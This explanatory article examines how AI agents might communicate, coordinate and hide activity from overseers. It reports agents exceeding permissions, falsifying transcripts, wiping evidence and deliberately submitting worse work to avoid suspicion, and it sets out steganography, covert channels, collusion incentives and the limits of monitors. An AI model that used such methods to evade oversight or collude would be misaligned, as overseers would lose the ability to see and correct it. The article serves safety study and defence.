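# Covert Communication and Coordination Among AI Systems

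## What would it mean for AI systems to act beyond human awareness?

AI systems communicate or coordinate covertly when they exchange information or act together without the people responsible for them noticing. AI safety researchers worry about this because most safeguards work only if somebody sees what a system is doing in time to stop it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what AI systems can do.

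An AI system acts beyond human awareness when people don't know what it is doing, whether or not it is hiding anything. The system may have concealed its actions, or its owners may have kept no log of them, or kept one and never opened it. Much of the argument over the events of 2026 is about which of these happened.

### Models, agents and the people watching them

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, that acts over many steps on its own. Scientific American defines the term similarly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that a model becomes an agent only when combined with a *harness*, a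 layer of ordinary software that processes its inputs, manages its use of tools and returns the results. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ considerably in what they can access and what records their actions leave.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, and a company can start thousands of them from the same weights. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which some of the agents coordinated on a shared message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That figure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. Instances with the same weights do not share a memory of what they are doing. If one instance finds a password during its task, the others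 get it only if it is passed to them.

Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out the model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation, but restrict what code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. For some tasks, OpenAI also turns off internet access.

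Most of what overseers know about an agent comes from text. Before it acts or answers, a model usually writes out some reasoning, its *chain of thought*, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likens to "thinking aloud". The *transcript* is the stored record of a whole run, including the reasoning, the actions and their results. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the run. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

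The *overseers* are the people responsible for knowing what an AI system does, and the software acting for them. A *monitor* is a program or a second model that reads the system's activity and raises alarms. Companies now run thousands of agents, so people can't realistically read everything themselves. In practice, they see what a monitor sends them and whatever else they happen to look at.

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users want. *Reward hacking* is a common form of it. Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts and reinforcing whatever scored well, and a model can get a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a decade-old example from OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course. OpenAI reports that most reward hacks are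 still simple, such as finding the answers on a public website. Anyone watching the boat game could see what the program was doing, and a good deal of misaligned behaviour is similarly visible.

### Why agents exchange messages at all

A furniture company might use two AI agents. A purchasing agent orders timber, hinges and varnish, and a bookkeeping agent matches suppliers' invoices to those orders and pays them. The finance manager oversees both and has to approve any order above €5,000. The agents need to communicate because the bookkeeping agent cannot match an invoice to an order it has no record of.

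Commercial products work on the same principle. Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026) explains that in popular coding tools, a main process breaks a step of the job into smaller steps and sends each to a secondary process, which may start further ones. People call the result a swarm, but Newport prefers "prompt management strategy", reasoning that many narrow requests to a model can give better results than one cluttered request. OpenAI trains and sells systems of this kind, and it holds that communication between agents is "not problematic behavior on its own". It objected to the July events because agents with different tasks had found their own way to collaborate, outside the tools and boundaries set for them.

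A monitor that flagged every message between agents would therefore sound constantly in the furniture firm, and the manager would soon turn it off. She needs to know whether anyone authorised the channel and whether the two agents had a legitimate reason to work together on the matter, and she can't tell either from the message alone.

### Three claims that often run together

Suppose the workshop urgently needs €12,000 worth of hinges. The books show three orders of €4,000, and the manager never gets to approve the purchase. This could have quite different causes, which people who talk about AI systems "conspiring" tend to treat as one.

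The first claim is that AI systems exchange messages without people seeing them. The purchasing agent may have reached the bookkeeping agent through a *covert channel*, a way of passing information that the firm did not intend or does not see. This claim alone implies little about harm, since the hidden message might contain only a delivery date, and the receiving agent might not act on it.

The second claim is that AI systems coordinate their actions. They may do this through messages, as when the purchasing agent asks for three separate payments and the bookkeeping agent agrees. They may also coordinate without messages. Suppose that over some months small orders have gone through faster than large ones, so the purchasing agent has come to favour them, while the bookkeeping agent has scored well by paying small invoices without queries. Each has adapted to the other. This is *tacit coordination*,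 and searching all their messages would reveal no agreement because they never made one. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) notes that research on collusion among agents ranges from tacit coordination in markets to covert exchange.

*Secret collusion*, in which two or more systems work together and conceal it from their overseers, is at the demanding end of that range. It is formally defined later, with the account of hidden channels. *Who Else Is In?* also points out that a would-be colluder must first find a willing partner, which much of the earlier work took for granted. Any peer it approaches might report it.

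The third claim, that AI systems act beyond human awareness, can be true of a single system. In the purchasing example, one agent splits the order by itself, and the bookkeeping agent pays three correct-looking invoices as instructed. Some of the more alarming reports of 2026 are of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Scientific American reported that most of that behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to Fortune (2026), agents in those tests created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped evidence of the processes.

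Evidence for one of these claims is poor evidence for the others. A laboratory result showing that two models can pass a hidden message does not establish that they would use it to act together. Blocking communication between the furniture firm's agents would prevent an agreement made by message, but it would not stop the tacit arrangement or the lone order-splitter. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue", and distinguishes breaking into and out of systems, which AI agents have already done, from full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, which remain hypothetical. He warns that people who blur these types may overreact to some dangers and be complacent about others.

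### Four ways activity escapes overseers

Whichever story about the hinges is true, it doesn't explain how the manager missed what happened. Activity can go unrecorded, unread or misunderstood, or someone or something can falsify the record of it. These cases are easiest to compare using the same event for each, in which the purchasing agent asks the bookkeeping agent to pay three invoices separately so that none of them goes to the manager.

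In the first version, the firm stores emails and payments but no transcripts, and it keeps no log of a folder where both agents can leave supplier documents. One agent puts the request in the folder, and a newer file soon replaces it. When the manager investigates a month later, she has nothing to examine. The firm has to start logging the folder or remove it, because a more careful auditor would have nothing to examine either.

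Now suppose the firm stores everything. The request is recorded in plain English, but nobody has opened that transcript or any of the several hundred others from the same month. More logging would only add to the unread transcripts. With this many to read, the firm needs a monitor that checks them all and a person responsible for responding to its alarms.

There is fair evidence that AI systems have often acted beyond human awareness because people were not paying attention. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 combined some overstepping of the task with some deception, and 5 involved steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. In none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its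 logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one "if applied", so what these cases lacked was human attention. The catalogue covers only known cases up to its cutoff, and it is biased because an incident that left no trace would never have been included. METR itself cannot rule out worse cases that companies missed or did not report.

In the third version, the manager does read the transcript but misunderstands it. The agents have worked together for half a year and have fallen into using "seasonal" as shorthand for an order split to stay under the limit. When she reads "hinges, seasonal, three parts", she thinks of the spring catalogue. The firm already has logs and alarms, but it also needs a way to establish what the agents' words mean. It could, for instance, check what the agents do each time "seasonal" appears, or require them to write in terms an outsider can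 follow.

Agents have developed something like this shorthand in practice. Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, put agents into simulated towns where they held roles, earned a currency and voted. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), drawing on reporting in the Guardian, recounts that the agents began using the phrase "the ledger remembers" to warn that the record of one's conduct would be consulted later. They used it more than five thousand times, though no researcher had written it or asked for it. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) overstates the same finding by describing it as secret codes, since all the transcripts were available. Much of the talk around the phrase was nonetheless impenetrable on first reading, and Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, said that being able to observe a system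 is different from being able to understand it.

In the last and worst version, the transcript shows the purchasing agent asking the manager for approval and receiving it, though no such exchange took place. A monitor that reads this transcript will pass it, and the more the firm relies on its transcripts, the more it will be misled. To detect the fabrication, the firm has to check evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as the manager's own mailbox, the supplier's order book or the bank statement, just as the flight-booking problem is solved by checking the airline's database.

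Falsification has also happened, on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Where the agents' reasoning gave a motive, it was to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case where the motive was to fool people. Even so, anyone reading the record would have been misinformed. Deletion, as in the British tests, is a borderline case because it starts as tampering with a record but leaves the overseer with nothing to look at, like the manager in the first version.

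Since the remedies differ, a firm can spend heavily on one and remain exposed to the other problems. A monitor can't catch anything in a folder that nobody logs, and even a perfect log won't explain what agents mean when they use a private vocabulary. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reflects the same division. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents has separate principles for traceable identity, auditability, runtime assurance, legibility and human oversight. Recording probably has to come first, if only because the other remedies depend on records.

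### Why the matter became practical in 2026

At the start of 2026, this was still largely a subject for forecasts and laboratory demonstrations. The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was published on 3 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). It found that models had become better at undermining oversight, for example by recognising when they were being tested. According to Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, it also found that agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make a real loss of control possible, though how long they could do so was growing rapidly.

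The Hugging Face incident came five months later. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and OpenAI now calls the episode a "warning shot". In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera is sceptical of the talk of AI "going rogue" but thinks that the summer's incidents turned a largely theoretical concern into a practical business issue. A commentator quoted in Fortune also worried about the language, saying that in an incident involving Anthropic's models, the agents had done just what people told them to do. That may be right, but people could have given those instructions without knowing what the agents were doing as they carried them out.

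In September, Reuters documented thousands more agents, apparently OpenAI's, that had used a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. The messages were on the open web, so Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was able to start finding further sites within hours by searching for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that his volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

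## Why might AI systems hide what they do from the people overseeing them?

The agents that traded test answers on a public wiki did little to cover their tracks, so it takes an argument to show that AI systems would hide anything. The usual one starts from incentives and has four premises:

1. A system's aims can differ from what its overseers want.
2. Being seen would cost the system something.
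3. The system can tell, at least some of the time, what its overseers are watching.
4. Other instances have a reason to help it, or at least to keep quiet.

If the first three conditions hold, a single system will sometimes conceal its actions. Secret collusion requires all four. There is good evidence for differing aims, but little for mutual help.

### Do their aims differ from what overseers want?

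Current AI systems routinely reward-hack, according to *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. For example, they write a test's expected answers into a program or play down problems in their own work. The analysis describes this misalignment as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to a general motive to do well in training and evaluations.

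That motive is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, behaves exactly like one that tries to please its users whenever the grader rewards what users want. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring whether the model's behaviour changed too (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

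They took two copies of the same model and trained each further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents described the opposite. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

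A positive result means that the model sides with its grader. The test can show this only if the grader's preferences conflict with the users'. When the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that the others probably agreed, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to serve its users.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to *checkpoints*, copies saved partway through training, of OpenAI's o3 model from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with its grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.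 For these averages, the researchers converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

Another test involved honesty, where the stakes are higher than in the use of quotation marks. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The documents therefore made it far more honest when it believed that honesty scored well, but did not teach it to lie.

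Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and a version of it that had learned to reward-hack. The reward-hacking version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

It is not clear how far this result generalises. The o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model gets, and most of the tests involved code. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce the tendency, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual. One course project can't settle which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that training automatically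 produces reward-seeking.

Theoretical work also offers a reason the tendency might spread. The habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced in every kind of task, whereas a trick that works only in a boat-racing game is reinforced only in that game. The habit's advantage therefore grows as developers add more kinds of task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it starts out very rare. For each tenfold drop in the reasoning's starting probability, the variety of training must be multiplied by about the same factor to compensate.

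Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a more general framework, trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which until now people have mostly argued about in words. It predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction doesn't cover hiding, but if a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, satisfying the monitor also works in many environments.

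Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute urge caution about this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare studies of *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Some evidence on reward-seeking is open to the same criticism, and Højmark and colleagues label the transcripts they quote as cherry-picked. Højmark and colleagues' main results are more reliable because they compare rates of behaviour under opposite conditions and do not depend on inferring a motive from a model's words.

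### What would being seen cost?

The furniture firm's purchasing agent loses nothing if the manager sees it order varnish. But if she notices that it has split the order for hinges, she may cancel the order or ask the developer to retrain the agent. How far a system would go to avoid this depends on its goals.

A model that pursues a high score has a reason to hide its actions only if being seen would lower that score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was plainly concealing what it had done, but for a modest purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents likewise wrote about fooling an automated scorer when they gave a reason for falsifying transcripts.

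A schemer would have more to lose from being discovered, because it would behave well in training only to serve some long-term goal, which developers could train away if they found it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think schemers may be rarer than models that simply want to score well. A schemer needs some extra reasoning, such as "score well, but only while this serves my real goal". If training never uses the second half of that rule, the model may lose it and be left seeking only to score well.

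This is a conjecture about how training shapes a model, and behaviour alone cannot confirm it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that, under oversight, a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake acts the same as one that uses approval to protect some other objective. The two would differ only once the overseers were gone or could no longer intervene.

### Can a system tell what its overseers are watching?

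Models can often tell that they are being tested, as Apollo Research reported of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025. That September, Apollo and OpenAI published stress tests of a training method that significantly reduced covert misbehaviour, but Apollo noted that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results. The models may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being tested.

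Højmark and colleagues had the same problem when they stated the grader's preference in a prompt. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer. This is partly why they implanted beliefs through documents instead. They also cite evidence that a model can be aware of being tested or graded without writing about it. A tool that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

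An AI system can recognise a test and still know little about where oversight is weak. The purchasing agent might correctly guess that the manager is giving it a trial order without knowing that nobody logs the shared folder. To exploit the folder, it would need to know how the firm monitors activity there, and a wrong guess could expose the agent.

### Means, motive and opportunity inside four companies

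METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined systems that AI companies were using for their own work. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR investigated whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups the findings under capabilities, alignment and safeguards, which roughly correspond to means, motive and opportunity.

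AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, the skills that concealment most requires.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR based this conclusion mainly on real incidents and on what the companies disclosed about training, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. These findings are more consistent with models trying to score well than with scheming.

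The companies' monitors, which limit a model's opportunity to hide harmful behaviour, caught many instances of it but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR judged that if they had, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models need to reason in writing on hard tasks, so a model would have had to plan the same attack in text that a monitor could read.

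METR concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a significant one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. But an active investigation begins only after somebody suspects something. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

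### How monitoring leaves the hidden part behind

Hidden misbehaviour can predominate even if no system ever decides to hide. Apollo Research lists selection pressure towards evading oversight as a separate problem from the incentives that reward deception.

Suppose a company's agents commit 1,000 misdeeds, of which 900 are visible to a monitor and 100 are hidden from it. Using the monitor, the company removes 95% of the visible ones and 10% of the hidden ones, which leaves 45 visible and 90 hidden. The company is much better off, because the total has fallen from 1,000 to 135 and there are fewer hidden misdeeds than before, but the hidden share has risen from 10% to 67%.

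Repeating the process makes the imbalance worse. The monitor leaves in place 90% of hidden misdeeds and 5% of visible ones, so each round multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The ratio rises from 1 to 9 at the start to 2 to 1 after one round and 36 to 1 after two, when 97% of the remaining misdeeds are hidden.

In the first round, the company's monitor catches 865 misdeeds, of which only 10, about 1%, are of the hidden kind. A manager who relied on these records would wrongly conclude that hidden misbehaviour hardly existed. Catalogues of known incidents similarly undercount hidden misbehaviour. To estimate how many hidden misdeeds the monitor missed, in this case 90, the company would need a check that does not depend on the monitor, such as a close audit of randomly chosen runs.

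This filtering does not change the agents themselves. But if developers also train the agents on the monitor's verdicts, penalising whatever it catches, they may reinforce the misbehaviour it misses, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments. The number of hidden misdeeds could then grow, as well as their share of the total. This could happen even if the agent did not know the monitor existed, as long as it had tried both visible and hidden misbehaviour and been penalised less for the hidden kind.

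### Would AI systems help one another?

A rogue system acting alone would be limited in what it could do. The more frightening scenarios involve large numbers of systems acting together. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation of those numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposes that the first AI system to match a human remote worker takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be equivalent to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

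Karnofsky argues that even if these copies were no cleverer than people, a population this large, with the skills of well-paid professionals, could earn money, buy more hardware and find somewhere safe from being shut down. He doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would help, because in his view the risk depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans.

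But he assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems would work together against humanity. A footnote suggests that they could do so by emailing one another, but he does not explain why they would want to. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects that the picture of hundreds of millions of AI researchers turning on their employer leaves out geopolitics and the messiness of events.

In a 2022 essay, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued against the view that very capable AI systems must inevitably collude. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument using elementary game theory. Collusion becomes harder as the parties become more numerous and diverse, and as more of them have adversarial roles. For example, one system might propose a design while others earn their scores by finding its flaws. A deliberate flaw then survives only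 if every reviewer who notices it keeps quiet. Drexler claims only that people can set up some groups of AI systems so that they don't collude, which would be enough to refute the view that collusion is inevitable.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this argument depends on whether the reviewers decide independently. Suppose a reviewer gains 10 if the scheme succeeds, loses 10 if someone exposes it and gains 1 for informing. If q is the chance that everyone else keeps quiet, joining the scheme is worth 10q − 10(1 − q), which exceeds 1 only if q is above 55%. With twenty other reviewers, each 90% likely to keep quiet and deciding independently, q is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the reviewer does much better by informing. But if the other twenty are copies of one model and all make the same choice, q is 90% and the reviewer does better by joining.

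Shared weights weaken Drexler's case considerably, because his conditions call for diverse systems and copies of the same model are not diverse. A company that uses one instance of a model to check another may in practice have only one reviewer.

Even diverse systems might cooperate against their overseers. If twenty systems much more capable than their overseers would all do better by cooperating, it may be naive to expect the overseers to keep them divided. The systems do not need to share a goal. Suppose two rivals each value full control at 1 and being shut down at 0. If they could defeat their overseers and then toss a coin for control, each would expect 0.5, which is better than being shut down. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers the plan of setting misaligned systems against one another, on the reasoning that systems that do not share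 our aims probably do not share each other's. It argues that they might ally anyway.

The coin toss leaves out some options, though. People can also offer one of the systems a deal, and that system may prefer a modest reward from its overseers to a half share promised by a rival that could cheat once the overseers were gone. The outcome would depend on who can make a believable promise. Systems that could inspect or accurately predict one another would have an advantage over people here, but Drexler's restrictions on communication and roles are meant to deny them that advantage.

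Whether AI systems would conspire also depends on what they are pursuing. Copies of a schemer with a goal for the world at large would share that goal, and any of them could advance it by helping another. Copies of a model that seeks a high score may not share a goal, since each could be seeking the score for its own task. One copy might even report another to raise its own score. The evidence from 2026 points mostly to score-seeking, which makes a lasting conspiracy less likely than Karnofsky's scenario assumes.

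AI systems that care only about their own scores will still cooperate when doing so doesn't lower those scores. Two agents taking the same timed test can both gain by swapping answers, even if neither cares what happens to the other afterwards. Rewarding them for informing on each other can encourage false reports, because a model that reports its peers to raise its score has just as much reason to report things that never happened.

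## How could information pass between AI systems without being noticed?

Two agents that would both gain by swapping test answers still need a place to leave them. The easiest place is a service that both can already reach and that nobody thought of as a place for messages, such as the furniture firm's folder of supplier documents. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, agents at OpenAI communicated through an internal service for distributing software packages. OpenAI describes this use as unexpected in its technical report on the incident. Agents can leave messages in such a place in plain English, because they are relying on nobody looking there.

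Agents can also use *steganography*, which means hiding information inside ordinary-looking messages, even ones their overseers read. A real order for varnish may also carry a second meaning for the bookkeeping agent. Slang that develops among agents, like that of the simulated towns, can have a similar effect even if the agents aren't trying to hide anything.

Programs that run on the same machine, or on machines near each other, also affect one another physically. One program's work may slow another down or warm its processor, and anything that one program can influence and another can measure could in principle carry a signal. Such channels can be very slow. *When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment at Ben-Gurion University in which two computers with no network connection, up to 40 centimetres apart, used heat to pass between one and eight bits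 an hour. At eight bits an hour, a 200-character request, with eight bits per character, would take more than eight days to send, while a single yes or no would take less than eight minutes.

Information can also pass through training data, without any running agent sending a message. Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and the new model can pick up a trait of the old one that appears nowhere in the text. The trait may be noticeable only in how the new model behaves.

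### The confinement problem

The theory of hidden channels is much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but it may still leak the data to the program's owner. If the program calculates wrongly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

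Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. A program can use storage that the program's owner can read. It can use a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services, whose amount might convey something about the data. Or it can use what he called a covert channel, which was never intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Later writers have used "covert channel" more broadly.

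Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered such total isolation quite impractical. His alternative was *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill, and the program's owner can only accept or refuse it. The operating system has to enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. Where this takes too many resources, the customer can instead limit how much information a channel carries. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted bill could leak no more than a few bits or tens of bits. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

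Limiting a covert channel's capacity reliably limits the harm only if harm grows with the amount leaked. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that it may not when the sender and receiver can both reason. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of a record over another, but two capable agents might both recognise which fact about a person would do the most damage, such as whether he is likely to default on a loan. The channel then needs to carry only a yes or a no. Leaking ten bits of a million-bit record may therefore harm the person as much as leaking all of it.

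Schroeder de Witt accepts that capacity limits still protect a long document whose value is spread over many pages, and still work against agents that lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact without discussing it. His argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it does not show how often real agents would settle on the same fact.

### Two prisoners under a warden

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed a problem closer to the furniture manager's. Two accomplices sit in separate cells and can write to each other only through the warden's men. The warden allows the letters because he reads them all and hopes to deceive the prisoners with forgeries. The prisoners accept these terms because they need to plan an escape, but they insist on including proof in each letter that it is genuine.

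Simmons showed that this proof can itself hold a hidden message. He later wrote in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a scheme with *r* bits of authentication can give up *l* of them to a covert channel, where *l* is less than *r*, leaving *r* − *l* bits to guard against forgery. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger who guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for hidden messages, he succeeds once in 4,096. The open part of the letter does not change, and the warden can read every word without noticing the hidden message. Simmons also found that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists can be as hard as breaking the cipher underneath it.

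The manager is in much the same position as the warden. She can read everything her agents write, but she cannot forbid them to write, because their work depends on it. Her agents are in a weaker position than the prisoners, because the prisoners could have agreed on a method before their arrest, while two agents that have never been in contact could not. Copies of one model, however, share everything they learned in training.

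### How well can any detector do?

Simmons's result concerned one kind of channel. In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin gave a general definition of secure steganography by treating the warden's job as a statistical test. Let P(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the message x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The *relative entropy* between the two is

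D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages. It is zero if the two senders write each message equally often, and it grows as their habits diverge. A scheme is secure to within ε if D(P‖Q) is at most ε. If ε is zero, no test of the text can do better than chance.

Any detector, however sophisticated, in effect divides all possible messages into those that set off its alarm and those that do not. Call the first set A. The detector's false-alarm rate is then P(A), the chance that an innocent message falls in the set, and its hit rate is Q(A). A result known as Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between them:

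Q(A) − P(A) ≤ √(ε/2).

With ε = 0.02, the gap is at most √0.01, or 0.1, so a monitor that flags 5% of innocent messages can catch no more than 15% of those with hidden content. If the firm's agents send 10,000 messages a month and ten of them hide something, the manager will get about 500 false alarms and, on average, at most 1.5 real ones. She would have to investigate more than 300 alarms for each hidden message she found.

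The monitor may find hidden messages easier to detect as the agents send more of them. For independent messages, the relative entropies add up, so 50 messages have a total of 50 × 0.02 = 1, and Pinsker's limit on the gap between her detection and false-alarm rates rises to √(1/2), or about 0.71. If she judges all 50 together and wrongly flags 5% of innocent batches, she might catch up to 76% of the batches with hidden messages. At 100 messages, Pinsker's limit reaches 1 and no longer restricts the gap, though a different inequality still keeps it below about 0.93. To keep Pinsker's limit at 0.1 over all 50 messages, the agents would need to reduce ε to 0.0004 per message.

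These figures are upper limits that an ideal detector, knowing both P and Q exactly, could at best approach. A real monitor knows neither. An agent's innocent messages depend on its task and instructions, and they change whenever the developer updates the model, so a monitor calibrated on winter orders may raise a false alarm at the spring catalogue. The monitor also does not know what scheme it is looking for or which 50 messages belong together. If only one message in ten has hidden content, the other nine dilute the evidence. Adding up the entropies can also mislead, because each message in a conversation responds to the one before, so the messages are not independent.

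However, the ceiling applies only to senders whose writing stays within ε. An agent that improvises a clumsy code may write very differently from an innocent one, and an ordinary monitor might catch it at once. The ceiling also covers only the text of the messages. If the manager can read the purchasing agent's chain of thought, or notices three orders of €4,000 for the same hinges, she has evidence that the calculation doesn't include.

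### A formal account of secret collusion

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. They define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the agents' designer intended. The collusion is secret when the agents use steganography to make their hidden communication look innocuous. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning because it excludes agents that plot in plain English and then delete the log.

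Their model allows any number of agents, and every subset of agents has its own channel, in which each member sees every message. An overseer watches for unwanted behaviour. The least powerful overseer they consider can only read the channels, while a more powerful one can also inspect the agents' internal states and simulate what they would do. An active overseer can insert its own messages, as Simmons's warden could, or alter the agents.

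They then show when secret collusion pays. Each agent's objective J is the sum of a main goal g, such as getting the hinges quickly, and a term h for the conditions attached to it, such as respecting the approval limit. Collusion raises g whether or not it is secret. It lowers h only if the overseer catches it. Secret collusion therefore scores higher than honest work, and as long as the penalty outweighs the gain, honest work scores higher than open collusion:

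J(secret collusion) > J(honest work) > J(open collusion).

Suppose the purchasing agent earns 10 points for honest work and 14 for collusion, but loses 20 if it is caught. Open collusion, which gets caught, then totals −6, while secret collusion totals 14, more than honest work. Motwani and colleagues stress that the agents need not intend to deceive. Training that rewards the total can produce secret collusion if the designers specified the objective badly.

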